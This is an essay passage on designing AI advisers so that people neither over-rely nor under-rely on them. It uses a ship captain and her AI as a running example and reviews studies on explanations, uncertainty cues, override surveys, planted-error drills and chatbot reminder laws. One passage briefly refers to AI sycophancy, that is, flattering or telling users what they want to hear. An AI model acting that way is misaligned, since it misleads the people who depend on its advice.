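In a study by Kim and colleagues, explanations made people follow an AI system called Theta more, whether it was right or wrong. Sources led people to follow more of its right answers and fewer of its wrong ones, but they still followed about two-thirds of the wrong ones. The rates for wrong answers were high partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people had got wrong in a pilot study.

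Sources can help only if they are good and people use them. In this experiment they were real and mostly accurate, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, participants got the answer right 37% of the time if they opened a source and 24% of the time if they had sources but didn't open any. Careful people may have been more likely to open sources, so the sources may not explain the whole difference.

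The best design also depends on how often the adviser is right. If people had followed Theta at the same rates but it had been right nine times in ten, their overall accuracy would have been about 63% with the answer alone, 69% with sources, 72% with explanations and 74% with both. The gain from explanations would come mainly from following a good adviser more often, not from spotting its errors, so explanations would be a poor choice for the captain if the few errors concerned the engine.

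Explanations seem most useful when they make checking easy. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, totalling 731 people, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. For advice about a bearing, a link to the vibration reading and the last inspection report would be more useful than three fluent paragraphs about wear.

Designers can also have an AI express doubt, through numerical scores or phrases such as "I'm not sure". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites research in which such expressions helped people recognise unreliable advice, think more deliberately and rely on AI less when it was wrong.

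*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) shows that such remedies can lead to under-reliance. The researchers recruited 400 people to answer two difficult logic questions and estimate the number of objects in two pictures. Everyone answered alone, then answered again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. Some people got plain advice. Others got advice with a reminder to verify it, with uncertain words highlighted, or with the final answer left for them to work out. The researchers mixed good and bad advice.

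| Version | Logic: good advice used | Logic: bad advice rejected | Estimates: good advice used | Estimates: bad advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 91% | 15% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 91% | 22% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 93% | 23% |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 63% | 67% | 43% |

In the table, almost any move towards the AI's number on the estimates counts as using its advice. Leaving the answer implicit helped people reject bad advice on both tasks, but on the estimates they also used much less of the good advice. Highlighting uncertain words helped people reject bad advice on the logic questions. They also used less of the good advice there, though chance could explain that drop. Only the simple reminder significantly improved the balance between using good advice and following bad advice, and only on the logic questions. None of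 the versions made people's final answers significantly more accurate.

The researchers warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder that never changes. If "Please verify this" appears under every answer, even one about where the spare lamps are kept, a captain will probably have stopped reading it by the time the AI diagnoses the bearing.

### Less human-like speech and separate voices

Giving AI systems a plainer manner is meant to reduce over-attribution, but the experiments on warmth give little reason to expect it to reduce over-reliance or the effects of sycophancy. Developers may do more by training systems for warmth and accuracy together.

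Crews may still prefer a plain-spoken assistant for work. Bensch, Bensch and Nilsson (2025), in *Advancing Intelligent Personal Assistants for Human Spaceflight*, interviewed three astronauts and 12 other spaceflight experts about voice assistants. Most favoured a neutral, logical assistant, especially in an emergency. One engineer wanted "a computer-style voice rather than pretending to be human" and disliked the idea of an AI that read his heart rate and spoke calmly to him. A few valued emotional cues, so Bensch and colleagues recommend letting astronauts adjust the assistant's style.

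The ship's AI could use one voice for advice and another for company. The change of voice might remind the captain that enjoying the AI's company is no evidence that its navigation advice is right. But if the companion voice agrees with the adviser voice, she may feel that she has two independent opinions, when both come from the same model. This idea needs a trial before anyone relies on it.

Separating the information seems more promising than separating the voices. The adviser could receive the sensor readings and the maintenance log but not the evening conversations, in which the captain may have said she hopes to avoid stopping the engine. It then couldn't tailor its advice to that hope. But it would also miss useful facts she mentioned in the evening, such as a makeshift repair, unless she entered them in the log.

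### Who may overrule the AI, and who reviews the captain

People who might depend on such systems want to keep the final say. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions* (Anderson, 2026) reports on a survey sent to 123 people in NASA's astronaut and analogue astronaut offices. Analogue astronauts take part in simulated missions on Earth. The survey presented four situations, from routine equipment checks to a hull puncture that was leaking air.

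Only 25 people completed the survey, and none of them wanted the AI to make decisions with full autonomy. Nearly all wanted a human to be able to override it at any time. Depending on the situation, up to 84% wanted its decisions to be fully explainable, and up to 92% wanted the AI to be at least 99% free of errors. Anderson gives a margin of error of about 17.6 percentage points, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply.

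These are preferences, so they don't show whether anyone would use the override when the AI was wrong. The experiment with Theta is also a reason not to treat the explanations people wanted as a safeguard.

An override is more useful if the crew know who may use it. The shipowner could let any officer or engineer demand a physical check without first proving the AI wrong, but let only the captain reject the AI's advice on a serious matter. A junior engineer who hears an odd noise from a bearing could then have it inspected, but a hunch alone wouldn't change the ship's plans. In an emergency with no time to find the captain, the officer on watch would need the authority to overrule the AI.

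Someone should also review how the captain uses the AI, because she can't easily see which of her habits have become careless. The first officer could go through the log with her each week, looking at what she accepted, what she rejected and what anyone checked. He would need the owners' backing, since she outranks him. He shouldn't read her evening conversations, or she may stop confiding in the AI or start asking for advice where nobody records it. The log should also note every update to the AI. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 sources, recommends that developers give users a record of changes that affect safety.

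Drills with planted errors could reveal over-reliance that would go unnoticed during months of correct answers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that used this method. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust in the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

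Dratsch and colleagues measured the problem but didn't test whether such exercises fix it. Even so, if the captain accepted seven of ten planted errors in a simulator, the owners would have a rough estimate of her over-reliance rate, and she would have a reason to take checking seriously.

Planting errors in the live system would be dangerous, because somebody might act on one. A drill could also make the captain too suspicious. At a realistic error rate of 5%, she would have to check about 200 answers to see ten errors, so most drills will have a far higher error rate than she should expect at sea. The trainers should tell her this afterwards and count the good advice she rejected as well as the bad advice she followed.

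### Reminders and the law

Lawmakers have focused mostly on companions, not advisers. WUWM (2026), a public radio station in Milwaukee, reports that states such as New York and California are asking companies to add reminders that chatbots are not real. California's law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. If a reasonable person could mistake a companion chatbot for a human, its operator must make clear that it is artificial. Operators must also have a procedure for handling conversations about suicide and self-harm. When they know a user is a minor, they must by default remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break.

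In December 2025, China's internet regulator published a draft of the country's 2026 rules on human-like AI services. The draft required providers to tell users they were talking to an AI, prompt them to pause after two hours of continuous use, and intervene when they showed signs of dependence or extreme distress.

These measures would hardly affect the captain's judgement. She is an adult who knows she is talking to an AI, so California's law would not require a reminder. Her half hour each evening is also well short of the two hours in the Chinese draft. None of these requirements addresses a wrong diagnosis of a bearing.

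Reminders might not help people like her anyway. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes an opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo. Laestadius says it would be a mistake to assume that mandatory reminders will greatly reduce the risks for "users who knowingly seek out a chatbot for conversation". These users already know that the chatbot isn't human. In the study by Colombatto and colleagues, people who saw little consciousness in ChatGPT followed its advice no less than others did.

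The two researchers also warn that reminders could worsen the distress of people who are already isolated. Someone who talks to a chatbot because she has nobody else may take "I am not human" as a reminder that she is alone. The concern is plausible, but it rests on argument rather than a trial. Michigan State University (2026), where Campos-Castillo works, reports that the pair want researchers to study how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best.

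The objection applies less to a single clear notice at the start than to constant interruptions, and some users may be confused about what the AI is. For the captain, a reminder about the task would be more useful than one about the AI's nature. A message such as "Nobody has inspected this bearing since March" gives her something to do without reminding her at three in the morning that she is alone.

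### A routine for the captain

The captain can keep the evening conversations as long as her routine keeps grave decisions out of them. Guingrich and Graziano found that three weeks with a companion chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health, although her voyage is much longer. She may also gain less than she hopes, because Li and colleagues consider the evidence that companion chatbots relieve loneliness over the long term to be still emerging.

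Before sailing, she and the first officer list the decisions where an error could stop the ship, run it aground or injure someone. The list includes the bearing but not the spare lamps. The owners set up the AI so that in conversation it can report an alarm but not give a diagnosis.

One evening in the fourth month, the captain is talking about home when the AI tells her that the engine readings need attention. She ends the conversation and goes to the control room.

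1. She looks at the vibration and temperature readings, then writes down what she thinks is wrong and how sure she is.
2. She asks the adviser, which has no access to the evening conversations, what could explain the readings and what would count against each explanation. It answers that a bearing is worn but should last until port.
3. The first officer, who hasn't seen that answer, sends an engineer to feel the bearing housing and listen to it.
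4. The captain compares the three opinions, decides whether to open the engine, and has the first officer log the decision and the reasons.

She could use the earlier figures to decide whether to open the engine. Opening it takes six hours and would reveal a mistake four times in five, while a breakdown would mean about 500 lost hours. If the engineer agrees with the AI, the chance that it is wrong is 1.3%, so opening the engine would save about 5 hours on average, slightly less than the six it takes. She therefore keeps the engine running and has him repeat the test on every watch. If he disagrees, the chance is about 17% and opening the engine would save about 70 hours on average, so she stops and opens it.

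The answer depends on the 5% she started with. If a recent update made her assume 10% instead, the engineer's agreement would lower her estimate of the risk only to 2.7%. Opening the engine would then save about 11 hours on average, so she should open it even though everyone agrees. She should also open it if a breakdown would put the crew in serious danger, unless the weather makes stopping more dangerous.

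On ordinary days the routine takes little time. Every second day, someone checks one of the AI's routine answers, chosen by a dice roll. Once a week, the captain and the first officer go through the log. If the captain has told the AI about a worry about the ship, she also tells the first officer the next morning, so that he can disagree. Whatever she told the AI about home can stay between the two of them, as far as the ship's privacy settings allow.
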